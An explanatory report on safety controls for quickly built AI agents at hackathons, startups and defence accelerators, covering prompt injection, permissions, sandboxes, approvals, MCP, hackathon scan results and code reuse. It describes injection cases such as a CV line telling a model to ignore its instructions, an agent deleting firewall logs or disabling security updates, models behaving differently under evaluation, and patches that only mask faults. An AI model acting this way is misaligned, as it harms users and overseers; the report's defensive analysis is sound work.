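# Safety practices in the rapid prototyping of AI agents at hackathons, startups and defence accelerators

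## What is a rapid agent prototype, and what are its safety controls?

A rapid agent prototype is a working AI agent that a small team builds in hours or weeks to show or test an idea, before any real user relies on it. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools, and uses the results to choose what to do next. A tool is a function that lets the agent act outside the model, such as a database query, a shell command or an email. Teams build these prototypes for competitions, investor presentations and military trials, and some later serve real users. Their safety controls are the measures that limit, check, record or reverse what the agent does. Most come from ordinary computer security and are older than language models. They are harder to apply to agents because an agent's sequence of actions is not fixed in advance.

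### How an agent works

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) traces a typical run in which a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The request goes to the language model along with a list of the available tools. The model returns structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a weather lookup for the user's city. The model cannot run the tool itself, so a surrounding program, the runtime, reads that text, makes the call and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model receives at the next step. The model then returns a request to write the figures to a file, the runtime writes the file, and the loop continues until the model returns a final answer. An incoming message or a timer can also start a run with nobody at the keyboard.

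Three features of this loop matter for security, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that manage computing infrastructure. Anything a tool returns can influence which tool the model picks next. Because it picks tools and arguments while the program runs, a developer cannot list the agent's actions beforehand. And agents increasingly keep a memory between sessions, so one bad input can have effects long after that session ends.

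An agent's runtime acts on the model's wrong answers, whereas a chatbot only displays them for a person to act on. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates this with an invented case. A company gives a software-update agent write access across the file system. An insider who is not in the IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion and no code checks who is asking. Harm can also occur without a malicious user. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime switches off security updates to avoid reboots.

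After the model requests a call and before the runtime executes it, ordinary code can refuse the call, record it or hold it for a human. Teams can add many of the controls below at this point, but a prototype will run with nothing there.

### The settings and the stages

A hackathon is a contest lasting a few hours or days in which teams build something and demonstrate it to judges, usually in a few minutes. An agent built at one often runs on a single laptop, for one user, on sample data. The short timetable suits vibe coding, which means building software by instructing an AI and accepting its code with little or no review. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) notes that vibe coders tend to "accept all changes" by default, which removes a chance to notice a missing check.

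A startup accelerator takes in young companies for a few months and gives them advice, contacts and usually money in return for shares. The programme often ends with a demo day, when founders present to investors. Founders have good reason to find customers before then, so a prototype may have real users while its builders still think of it as an experiment.

Defence accelerators, such as NATO's DIANA programme, do similar work for companies whose products have military uses, and may also offer access to test sites and serving personnel. A defence prototype contract pays a firm to build and demonstrate a working system for the armed forces. In the United States, these contracts are often "other transactions", agreements outside most of the usual procurement rules. If the prototype succeeds, the government can in many cases award the production contract without a second competition.

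The stages have the same names in every setting. A prototype is a working version that nobody relies on yet. A pilot is a limited trial with real users before general release, and production is general service. A deployed agent is one in a pilot or in production. These terms describe who relies on the agent, not how well it was built. A team can move from prototype to pilot in an afternoon by sharing a link.

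Moving a prototype into real use changes what the same code has to withstand. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) describes a demonstration with a single tool that adds items to a shopping cart. It works for one user on one machine. In production, a dozen agents use the server at once, and somebody has to check that one customer's agent cannot touch another customer's cart. The demonstration could not have shown that this check was missing, since there was only one cart. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a similar case in which a developer puts up a trivial weather service without restrictions and someone later repurposes it to handle sensitive data about people or assets at the location, without anyone deciding that the new use should go without controls.

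### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The candidate doesn't need access to the system. If the system can also call tools, in the worst case an attacker could do anything they could do with direct access to those tools.

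The title refers to an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent that attack with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data to the database separately so that the data is never executed. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the CV and the tool results as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Researchers train models to give priority to the developer's instructions, mark outside text as data, and build detectors for attacks. David C accepts that these measures make an attack harder but thinks it quite possible that none will ever eliminate the vulnerability.

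That judgement is about how current models work, and a future design could overturn it, but a team building an agent now still has to plan around it. The practical advice is to limit the damage. David C passes on a simple rule that when a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, an agent that reads email from strangers should not have any tool that its owner wouldn't let a stranger use.

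Injection can also cause failures that a model could produce by accident. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security and safety in tool-connected AI, describes an attacker who plants a document in a company's knowledge base, after which the model wrongly treats deleting a database as permitted. A check that blocks the deletion works whether the cause is an attack or an error, without having to distinguish between them.

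### Controls that ordinary code enforces

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on agent security, respondents widely agreed that basic cybersecurity practice still applies but needs adapting. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) draws the most useful distinction among the controls. Some restrict what an agent can do even after an attacker has taken control of its reasoning. Others judge whether a particular action is appropriate in its context, and they can get this wrong.

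Least privilege, a control of the first sort, means giving a program only the access its task needs. An agent that books meetings for one person, for example, can see only that person's calendar. This limits the harm from any error or injection. It cannot prevent misuse of access that the task requires, so an agent whose job is to send email can still send the wrong email. Teams can reduce this risk by separating read access from write access. According to Kearns, GitHub gives the agents in its own automated workflows read-only access and passes their changes through a separate job with its own permissions.

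Authentication checks who a user or agent is, and authorisation checks whether that user or agent may see or do a particular thing. Together they keep one customer out of another's records, but a system can have authentication without authorisation. Kearns points out that a cart number in a request identifies a cart but doesn't show that the caller may use it, so the server has to check ownership on every call. Even then, an agent with wide permissions may do something for a junior employee that the employee could not do directly. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

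An agent typically holds several passwords and keys, which need separate care. An API key lets a program use another service, and anyone who copies the key can usually use the service too. Teams can keep keys out of the source code and the model's context, and can issue credentials that expire when the job ends. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but the agent can still misuse a key while it is valid.

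A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent's code can reach, so a destructive command damages a disposable copy instead of the developer's laptop or the company's server. It doesn't protect systems outside the sandbox that the agent can reach through its tools, as it often can. If the agent has a payment tool, for example, it can spend real money even when its code runs in a sandbox.

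Limits on steps, time or spending stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. Kearns reports that in one GitHub workflow, which only had to scan local file changes, the agent called a repository-search tool 342 times in a single run, 58 per cent of all its tool calls. A cap would have stopped those calls sooner, but caps do little against a single harmful action, since deleting a database may take one call.

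Logging records the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. It doesn't block anything, but without it a team may be unable to reconstruct what happened. It can also give early warning of an attack. David C notes that attackers usually need several attempts, so failed tool calls may show up before a successful attack. Somebody has to look at the log, and the agent must not be able to alter it.

The last controls in this group, undo and shutdown, act once something has gone wrong, though neither can recall a sent email or a leaked file. Undo covers backups, saved versions and changes that take effect only after a delay. Shutdown means a way to stop the agent mid-task and withdraw its access. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) includes mechanisms to intervene or shut down safely in its guidance for government AI agents.

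Controls enforced in code are only as good as their rules. A list of permitted commands can be incomplete or out of date, and a rule that is too strict will break the product, which tempts the team to loosen it.

### Controls that depend on judgement

A guardrail is a filter that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Some guardrails match fixed patterns, and others use a second model as the judge. They catch crude attacks and accidental disclosures. David C considers lists of forbidden phrases weak because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. A second model is weak for a different reason, which is that it also has to read the attacker's text. But some decisions cannot be reduced to a fixed rule. For example, whether a customer's address belongs in a reply depends on who is asking and why. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* therefore combines filters with hard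 restrictions.

Approval is a human's explicit permission before the agent carries out an action. It can stop a mistake that nobody wrote a rule to prevent, but ordinary code has to block the action until the human answers. A prompt that tells the model to ask before deleting anything looks the same as a real approval step in a demonstration, but it fails the first time the model does not ask. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Even when the approval step is sound, people click "allow" without reading, and the NSA warns that a tool the user has already approved can often change its behaviour later without a new request for consent.

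Tests run the agent on prepared cases, and in red teaming, people or programs attack it. Both find faults before users do, but neither can show that no faults remain. Livshits argues that failing to find a flaw in AI-written code is weak evidence that none exists, because often the search simply never reached the right place, and a real attacker can look for longer. The argument applies at least as strongly to agents, because nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, some models may also behave differently under evaluation, which would make a clean result even weaker evidence.

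### Agent frameworks and MCP

A team in a hurry has little reason to write the agent's loop from scratch. An agent framework, such as LangChain or CrewAI, is a code library that supplies the loop, the tool handling and a set of defaults. Unless the team changes them, these defaults determine, for example, whether a tool call runs immediately or waits for approval, and how many steps the agent may take.

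The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released it in November 2024. The Model Context Protocol project likens it to a USB-C port. A developer writes one MCP server for a calendar or a database, and any compatible agent can connect to it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the development kits a month. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how many agents are in use.

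MCP makes connections easy but leaves much of the security to whoever builds on it. In May 2026 the NSA found that authorisation was optional in MCP and that approval steps and thorough logs were up to the implementer. In one case it describes, users of a GitHub connection gave its tools blanket access to act for them, and a malicious tool could then copy material from private code repositories into public ones. A revision of 28 July 2026 brought MCP's authorisation rules closer to the login standards that large companies already use. It also removed the protocol's built-in sessions, so a server that needs to remember a customer's cart must now track the cart and its owner itself. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the overhaul as a shift of critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Buyers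 can therefore learn very little about a product's security checks from the fact that it supports MCP.

### How a deployed agent comes to have a control

Suppose a survey finds that most deployed agents have an approval step. The step may have been in the prototype and stayed there, the team may have retrofitted it (added it to a system designed without it), or prototypes without it may never have reached users, perhaps because customers' security reviewers rejected them. Only the first is survival in the strict sense. The third is a filter on the whole group of agents, and it raises the share that have the control even if no team changes its code.

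In an invented example, 20 of 100 prototypes have an approval step, and 10 of the 100 reach users. If the step doesn't affect which ones reach users, and no team adds or removes it, about 2 of the 10 will have it. If the survey instead shows it in 8, teams may have added it to the other 6 later, or reviewers may have let through 8 prototypes that had it from the start and only 2 that did not. The survey result is 80 per cent either way, but the lesson for a hackathon team differs. In the first case, a team can leave the step out and add it later, as most did. In the second, most prototypes never reached users because they lacked it. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to record what the 100 prototypes contained before anyone knew which would ship.

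## Which safety controls do hackathon teams build?

Most hackathon teams appear to add no guardrails to their agents. Some have built stronger controls, such as narrow permissions, ownership checks and sandboxes, but there is no good count of how many. The best figures come from one event in Warsaw in April 2025, where a security company scanned all 40 projects. These figures need careful interpretation, mainly because of what the scanner counts.

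### The Warsaw scan

OpenAI and AI Tinkerers, a network of local groups for people who build with AI, held the hackathon on 25 and 26 April 2025. SplxAI's *OpenAI Used Agentic Radar to Judge Europe’s Largest AI Hackathon* (2025) reports more than 1,000 applicants and 40 selected teams. The teams had 24 hours, and all of them used the OpenAI Agents SDK. SplxAI ran every project through Agentic Radar, its open-source scanner for agent code, and the judges used the output as one of their main scoring tools. The average project had four agents and three tools, and the largest had 17 agents.

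According to SplxAI, 98 per cent of the teams added no protection beyond what the language model already provides. None had a defence against data-source poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious content in material that the agent reads, or supply-chain poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with software that the team builds on. Harmful content and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions) were among the biggest concerns of 86 per cent of participants, yet only 10 per cent added their own safety layer.

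The Agents SDK includes a simple way to add guardrails. According to SplxAI, most teams left them out because, in early testing, they made results less accurate and caused more wrong refusals. This is plausible, since judges watching a demonstration of a few minutes will notice an agent that refuses a reasonable request but probably won't notice a missing filter. But SplxAI doesn't say how many teams gave this reason or how much accuracy they lost. The reason is also specific to guardrails. A read-only database login, for example, doesn't make a model refuse harmless questions, so a team that left one out must have had another reason or never thought of it.

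ConNect, which plans activities for parents and children and generates illustrated stories for them, reached the final despite a poor scan. Most of its 17 agents had no guardrails, and the scanner listed more than 20 vulnerabilities. SplxAI singles out the project and still praises its architecture.

### What the scanner counted

SplxAI made the scanner, sponsored the event and sells security testing for agents, which it advertises in its article. Comet's *OpenAI x AI Tinkerers Hackathon*, a page from another sponsor, confirms the dates and SplxAI's sponsorship. A bleak result is good for SplxAI's business. That alone doesn't make the result wrong, but the figures have other problems.

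Of the 40 teams, 98 per cent is 39, which leaves one with any added protection. But SplxAI also reports that 20 per cent of projects, or eight, had some safeguard against intentional misuse, and that 10 per cent, or four, added safety layers. The article's conclusion gives the share of teams with no additional security measures as 80 per cent. The 86 per cent figure cannot be a share of the 40 teams, since 34 teams would be 85 per cent and 35 would be 88. It may come from a survey of individuals, though SplxAI doesn't describe one, so the gap between worry and action may compare two different groups.

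SplxAI also mistakenly describes MCP as a way to oversee an agent's actions and reasoning, and is surprised that only 3 per cent of teams used it. MCP only connects agents to tools, so a team that doesn't use it has not left out a safety control.

The article lists 20 of the 40 projects with their agents, tools and "detected risks". Grouping them by number of agents brings out a pattern:

| Agents in the project | Projects | Tools per project | Detected risks per project |
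|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 to 3 | 6 in every case |
| 3 | 7 | 0 to 9 | 12 to 18 |
| 4 or more | 8 | 0 to 9 | "20+" in every case |

The number of risks rises with the number of agents and hardly depends on the tools. A single agent has six risks whether it has three tools or none. This is odd for a security measure, because an agent needs tools to do damage outside the model. The scanner found no tools in six of the 20 projects.

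The six probably comes from the scanner's fixed list of safeguards, which appears in a full scan report. Agentic Radar (2025) generated the report on 16 May 2025, three weeks after the event, for a project named "openai-hackathon-2025-main", which uses four agents to plan dates and other meetups. The scanner checks each agent for the same six safeguards: a limit on input length, and measures against harmful content, jailbreaks, use for unrelated tasks, leaks of personal data, and disclosure of the agent's instructions. A safeguard is rated "full" if the agent has both a guardrail and a relevant line in its instructions, "partial" if it has only one of these, and "none" if it has neither. For input length, only a guardrail counts. All 24 ratings in this project are "none". The explanations for the ratings mention missing guardrails and missing instructions but do not record any successful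 attacks.

So the Warsaw risk counts most likely measure missing safeguards, up to six per agent, rather than confirmed flaws. If so, the 12 listed projects with one or three agents had nine of a possible 156 safeguards, and six of those nine were in a single project. This supports SplxAI's general picture but not the 98 per cent figure, because four of the 12 projects had at least one safeguard. Those safeguards may have been lines in the agents' instructions, and the 98 per cent may count only guardrails, but SplxAI doesn't say so.

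A line in the agent's instructions is a weak safeguard. A team could raise a rating from "none" to "partial" by telling the agent to keep its instructions secret, but the model might still reveal them. The six checks omit controls enforced by ordinary code, so a team that built a sandbox, narrow permissions and an approval step would get the same ratings as a team that built none of them. The checks don't cover poisoned data or software packages either, so it is unclear how SplxAI established that no team had a defence against them.

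In the meetup planner, some of these gaps matter much more than others. One of its agents receives the name, age and gender of the user's companion, so a leak of personal data would matter as soon as real people used the planner. Another agent is instructed to make reservations but cannot, because its only tool is a web search. If the team later added a booking tool, the agent would need a spending limit and probably an approval step, but leaving out both would not change any of the six ratings.

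It is safest to say that between 32 and 39 of the 40 Warsaw teams added no safeguard of the kinds the scanner recognises. The sample is also small compared with the 1,536 projects that Google Cloud received in a single agent contest in 2026. The Warsaw teams used the models available in spring 2025. Coding agents now write much more of a typical project, and they may add safeguards that nobody asked for or leave out ones that a human programmer would have included.

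### Three flaws from New York

The Warsaw scan produced counts but no confirmed flaws. Confirmed flaws were found at an event in New York on 1 April 2025, held by the OWASP Gen AI Security Project, part of a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The project gave builders two hours and invited them to make insecure agents, "knowingly or unknowingly". Scanners from SplxAI and another company, Pensar, then examined the code, and the organisers published three examples of the flaws but no counts.

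One project used several agents to collect clinical trials from the web and match them to patients in a local database. Nothing checked the user's request before it reached the agents, so a user could get them to edit a patient's record. The organisers describe this as a failure to validate the prompt. A prompt filter would stop some attempts, but giving the agents a read-only database login would be better. Edits would then fail however the user worded the request, and the agents could still match patients to trials, which only requires reading the database.

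Another agent summarised text and stored every user's past conversations in one shared place under their user IDs. Anyone who guessed another person's ID could add misleading text to that person's history, and the agent would include it in the stored summary. Kearns describes the same mistake with an unchecked cart number. A guardrail would help little because the misleading text could look ordinary.

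An agent for querying databases had a tool that used a language model to rewrite and improve a query, then ran the result without checking it. A bad rewrite could therefore delete data even without an attacker, unless the database login's permissions prevented it.

The organisers call such findings "prevalent" at the event but publish no counts, and counts would not mean much because they had asked for insecure agents. The builders ranged from students to senior technical architects, but without a breakdown by experience, it is unclear whether the architects did better. The examples show that a project could pass all six of Agentic Radar's agent checks and still let one user write to another's memory.

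### Contests with a security theme

Teams build security tools when an event asks for them. The AWS AI Agents Hackathon, held in San Francisco in autumn 2025, had a cybersecurity theme, and its organisers urged teams to protect sensitive data and include proper security controls. More than 250 developers built over 50 projects, according to Semgrep's *What a Hackathon Reveals About AI Agent Trends to Expect in 2026* (2025). Many of the projects Semgrep featured used the code scanner it sells, so its selection probably favours such projects.

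One of those projects, AgentSafe, examines an MCP server before an agent connects to it. It looks up the security record of the company that hosts the server and scans the server's public code for problems such as leaked passwords or unsafe access to files. The agent makes no call until it has the result. This inspection can't catch a server that changes afterwards, though, and the NSA has warned about tools that do this. Another project, Darwin, gives several models the same coding task and uses Semgrep's scanner to eliminate weak code. A third, Udon Cat, is a browser extension that scans AI-written code before it leaves the browser.

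All of these are security products, but a team can build one without securing its own agent. AgentSafe, for example, needs access to outside services, and an attacker could plant instructions in the code it inspects. Semgrep doesn't report how many of the 50 or so projects limited what their own agents could do.

A smaller event, the Secure Agents Buildathon in San Francisco, had six entries. AI Tinkerers' *Hackathon Project Gallery* lists in first place a firewall that cleans the messages between an agent and its MCP tools to block injected instructions and data theft. The gallery contains no test of how many attacks the firewall blocks. Second place went to a team that builds agents for offensive security (finding and exploiting weaknesses in other systems). One of the remaining entries was about agents in a video game.

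### Hackathons where AI writes the code

Two groups of researchers have studied vibe-coding hackathons. Neither group tested the projects' security, and most of the projects were ordinary web applications rather than agents. The studies are still useful for seeing what beginners pay attention to when a model does the programming.

*Code for All* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long online contest with 229 registered participants, 40 graded projects and 34 responses to a follow-up survey. Participants had to submit the AI's code without editing it by hand. Judges scored five criteria at 20 points each. Safety appears only as one of five items under "prompt quality", so a project without any safeguards would lose at most a few points out of 100.

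One participant with half a year of coding experience used ChatGPT to build an application that records a user's blood pressure and sends reminders to take medicine. When the participant asked for a way to change the password, ChatGPT's plan required the user to enter the old password first, which the participant had not requested. A model can evidently add a familiar control without being asked, at least when it is part of a standard feature. The judges gave the project 19.67 out of 20 for prompt quality. Chen and colleagues report no test of whether one patient could open another's readings.

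A more experienced pair, with three and four years of programming, built a marketplace for students and made their own decisions about authentication and moderation. The contrast suggests that experience matters, but it compares only two projects, which were of different kinds. In the survey, eight respondents wanted more training sessions, on topics including secure development. Chen and colleagues also warn that vibe coders may trust a model despite security errors in its code.

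*Can you feel the vibes?* describes a one-day event that Gama, Calegario and colleagues (2025) ran at a Brazilian university for 31 students in nine teams. After choosing an idea, the teams had five hours to build it. Of the 27 students who answered the exit survey, 22 thought their application had a small or moderate number of bugs, two thought it had severe bugs, and three thought it had none. These are students' impressions of bugs in general, and a missing authorisation check doesn't seem like a bug to the person who built the application, because the application still works.

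In ten interviews, students said time pressure led them to trust the AI too much. "When time was tight, we threw things at the AI and problems started," one of them said. Gama and colleagues conclude that engineering practices such as testing remained limited in a one-day format. The judges rewarded technical quality, innovation and social relevance. One of the two winners was a map of safe places and events for LGBTQIAP+ people. Its user data could be dangerous if misused, but this may never have become a practical problem because the organisers had no plans for continuing the projects.

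### What the judges reward

Published judging rules help to explain what teams build, because a team that wants to win has good reason to skip a control that takes time and earns no points. The seven contests in the table are a convenience sample from web searches for the judging criteria of agent hackathons. The only requirement for inclusion was a readable page from the organiser, and two organisers account for five of the seven contests.

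Two of the contests are Microsoft's, the AI Agents Hackathon, which has its own *Official Rules*, and a contest under the rules for its Agents Academy. Three are from the AI Tinkerers network, which published judging criteria for each. *Detailed Evaluation Criteria & Rubric* covers a contest in Durango, Mexico, built around OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. *Judging Criteria for the One-Person Unicorn Hackathon* covers an event in Paris, and a third set covers a New York contest on conversational agents. The other two are *Microsoft AI Hackathon 2026*, from the software developer conference VSLive!, and the chipmaker NVIDIA's contest for its Agent Toolkit.

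| Contest | Date | Weight of safety or security | What the rules ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tinkerers, Durango | Undated | 25% | Data privacy, defence against prompt injection, measures against made-up answers |
| Microsoft, Agents Academy | May–June 2026 | 10% | "Solid patterns, avoids obvious pitfalls" |
| VSLive! | 2026 | Own criterion, no percentage listed | "Safety & security considerations" |
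| Microsoft, AI Agents Hackathon | April 2025 | No separate weight | Items on responsible AI and security inside two criteria worth 20% each |
| AI Tinkerers, New York | December 2025 | None | – |
| AI Tinkerers, Paris | Undated | None | – |
| NVIDIA, Agent Toolkit | Undated | None | – |

The weight given to safety ranges from zero to a quarter of the marks within AI Tinkerers, so even one network seems to have no common standard. The Durango rules are the most demanding. They call for secure handling of API keys and prevention of unauthorised tool use, which goes well beyond filtering bad language. They also cover whether the agent confirms critical actions before carrying them out, but under a separate communication criterion worth 10 per cent in total.

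Microsoft's 2025 rules cover "security best practices" in the same question as documentation, comments and instructions, one of three questions in that criterion. If judges weighted every item equally, security would count for less than 2 per cent of the total. The same rules class human involvement in the agent's decisions as an "advanced usability" feature. The 10 per cent in the 2026 Agents Academy rules is clearly higher, but still below the 15 per cent for user experience and presentation.

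Some judging criteria may discourage safety controls. The Paris judges scored autonomy and how well the product could grow "with minimal human ops". Making an agent wait for a human's approval would work against both goals. In New York, the top mark for technical complexity required several agents working together on real-world data, and "deployment readiness" counted towards impact. No criterion covered whether the agent was safe to deploy, so a team seeking top marks would have reason to let its agents do more and would get no credit for limiting them.

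A control also has to be visible to judges. Both Microsoft contests require a demo video of at most five minutes, which can show an agent asking for approval but not whether it waits for the answer before acting.

One encouraging case comes from a contest that rewarded such work. *Agents League* (aycabas, 2026) announced a two-week Microsoft competition in February 2026. Its enterprise track offered bonus points for several features, including OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to a user's account without handing over the password. Microsoft (2026) reports that a winning enterprise agent had human approval steps and detailed activity logs, but does not report any test of these controls. The agent's builder had up to two weeks, compared with 24 hours in Warsaw.

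## How much competition code is used after the event?

Most hackathon teams stop working on their projects within days, so the safety controls missing from a typical project probably never matter. But a few per cent of projects are still active after half a year, and other developers copy files from about two in five projects, usually without the original team knowing. Complete systems are harder to reuse. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, required the finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge to publish their systems, but researchers had to replace much of what the winning system ran on before it worked outside the contest.

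### How many projects continue

Researchers usually measure continuation by commits, or saved sets of changes to a project's code. *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020) followed 592 projects from 73 hackathons held in spring 2018. After the event, 35 per cent of the projects had at least one commit. The share still active fell to 17 per cent by the sixth day and to 3.55 per cent, or 21 projects, after five months.

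McIntosh and Hardin got a similar result from 11,889 projects at US student hackathons in 2018 and 2019. Wilson (2021) reports in *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* that 77 per cent of commits came in the first week, and only 7 per cent of projects had any activity six months after the event. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) reports commits after the event in 11.5 per cent of projects, or 21.2 per cent of those with public code. The lower figure is too pessimistic because it counts every project without public code as abandoned.

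Teams' stated plans are a poor guide to whether their code is used later. More than half of the teams in the study by Nolte and colleagues said they would continue their projects. Most wanted to add features, and some wanted to finish the prototype or find more users. The study's categories for these plans don't include testing or security, so it is unclear whether any team intended to work on either.

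Projects were more active in the first six days after the event if they had won one of a few prizes at a large event, used many technologies, or started on the code beforehand. Projects lasted longer when team members had varied skills that suited the project and wanted to expand its reach. Winning did not predict longer activity. If that still holds, judges who reward safety may improve what teams build without much influencing which projects survive.

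At these rates, between one and three of the 40 Warsaw projects would still have been active after half a year. This is only a rough guide to how many were still in use, because commits don't measure use. A team can put an agent online and never touch the code again, so the project counts as abandoned while it serves users without security fixes. A team that founds a company may move its code to a private repository and also disappear from the count.

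### What other developers copy

Hackathon code can stay in use after its project ends if somebody copies it. Five researchers traced such copies in two studies: *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (Imam, Dey and colleagues, 2021) and *One-off Events?* (Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues, 2022). The second study uses the same data and adds surveys. The researchers started with 60,479 projects on Devpost, a website where hackathon teams list their entries. Of these, 23,522 linked to a repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and the researchers found 22,183 of those repositories in World of Code, a database of public code.

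World of Code gives each version of a file a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint in every project, so the researchers could look up when a file first appeared and which other projects later contained it. Devpost lists only a hackathon's end date, so the researchers assumed that each event had started 72 hours earlier.

About 86 per cent of the code files in the hackathon repositories were older than the event, while 9 per cent dated from the event itself and 5 per cent from afterwards. By lines of code, the shares were 78, 8 and 14 per cent. Most of the older files belonged to frameworks and libraries, so even before AI wrote code, a hackathon project consisted largely of code that its team had not written.

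Team members created 581,579 of the files during the events, and 28.8 per cent of these later appeared unchanged in at least one other project. Almost 60 per cent of hackathon projects had no files reused. Reuse peaked soon after the event and then levelled off, but some files were still being copied two years later.

These files reached 1.37 million projects, but Mahmoud and colleagues report that only 8.85 per cent of the reused files appeared in more than one project. If that is right, fewer than 15,000 files account for at least 1.2 million of the receiving projects. These are probably generic files that many programs need, so their reuse is weak evidence of whether hackathon products survive. The researchers found that 9 per cent of the reused files went into "large" projects, but a project needed only more than six developers or more than 14 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) to count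 as large. Neither study examined whether the receiving projects had real users.

Files were more likely to be reused if they came from a project with a larger team, more technologies, more code or an open-source licence. Reuse was less likely when code made up more than 60 per cent of a project's files, perhaps because those teams left no time for documentation. These are correlations, so adding a licence may not by itself increase reuse.

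The surveys suggest that authors rarely know when their code is reused. Of 178 respondents whose code had been reused, only about 15 per cent were aware of it. The sample may be unusual, since fewer than 3 per cent of the people invited gave usable answers. An author who doesn't know about a copy can't warn its user when somebody finds a flaw.

Developers can also copy code without its safeguards. For example, one file in an agent project might let the agent edit customer records, while another requires approval first. Copying only the first file would let an agent edit records without approval. The studies did not examine security, so they don't show how often this happens.

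Tracing identical files also misses a lot of reuse. It does not count a file that a developer copies and then changes, for example by adding a permission check before saving it, or a single copied function. Nor can it detect reused ideas, yet about 31 per cent of the hackathon participants surveyed said they had reused the idea behind their project. A team may also rebuild the same design in an empty repository, where it can add controls but may repeat its earlier mistakes.

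All these figures are old. Most of the hackathons in the reuse studies took place in 2016 and 2017, and the typical project was a web or mobile application. Coding agents may have reduced copying, because a developer can now ask for new code instead of searching for somebody else's. They may also have led teams to continue projects they would once have dropped, because continuing now takes less work.

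The data needed to measure how much competition code stays in use may already exist. *HackRep* (Halmans, Paganini and colleagues, 2026) collected 100,356 hackathon repositories from the previous five years. It estimates that the average event lasted 36 hours and the average team had three members, but it does not report what share of projects continued after the event, and it leaves code quality for later research. A researcher could search this collection for agent projects and check which controls they contain and which projects are still active.

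### A contest meant to produce lasting systems

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to develop AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. Each system consisted of one or more agents that looked for flaws, produced inputs that triggered them, and wrote patches to repair them. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours on real software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

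The scoring gave teams a reason to get patches right. According to *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), a correct patch earned 3 to 6 points, while an input that proved a flaw existed earned 1 or 2. Faster submissions earned more. The organisers then multiplied a team's score on each challenge by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were correct.

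This penalty is mild until accuracy gets very low. A team that was right half the time lost about 6 per cent of its points, and one that was right 40 per cent of the time lost 13 per cent. Team Atlanta, the winner, put its own factor at 0.9999 and its rival Theori's at 0.9044. Theori had submitted some patches without first triggering the flaw, a risk that Team Atlanta decided not to take. Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalties and would otherwise have finished second. Another team, Fuzzing Brain, finished fourth although only 23 per cent of its patches were correct. A software maintainer who had to read all those patches would tolerate far fewer wrong ones.

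Fuzzing Brain vibe-coded more than 90 per cent of its system, but this is not a good explanation for its low accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, and Theori's patches were only slightly more accurate, at 32 per cent.

To count as correct, a patch had to remove the flaw without breaking the software. It also had to withstand the crashing inputs found by every team, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025), an account by the eventual runner-up. This made it harder to score by blocking a single input. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a patching system, adds that the organisers checked submitted patches by hand after the contest.

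Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and checked automatically that each patch built, stopped the crash and passed the software's own tests. Experts then reviewed the patches that had passed and found that 38 per cent of Claude Code's and 46 per cent of the other agent's were wrong. Some stopped an endless loop with an arbitrary limit but didn't fix its cause. Others changed what the software did in ways its tests didn't cover. The agents used 2025 models, and current ones probably do better.

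### What the contest supplied

Each finalist received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. No team used up either allowance. Total spending was $359,000, according to slides from AIxCC, or 38 per cent of what the seven teams could have spent. The contest was therefore a weak test of the spending limits. The teams had also written their own code to track and cap model costs, and one team, Shellphish, later reported setting its model budget incorrectly.

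The systems ran on Microsoft Azure machines reserved for the contest. The rules prohibited human interaction once the final had started, so the teams could not intervene and no system could ask a person to approve a patch. This was reasonable for a test of autonomy and carried little risk, because the patches went to the organisers for scoring and not into software that people were using.

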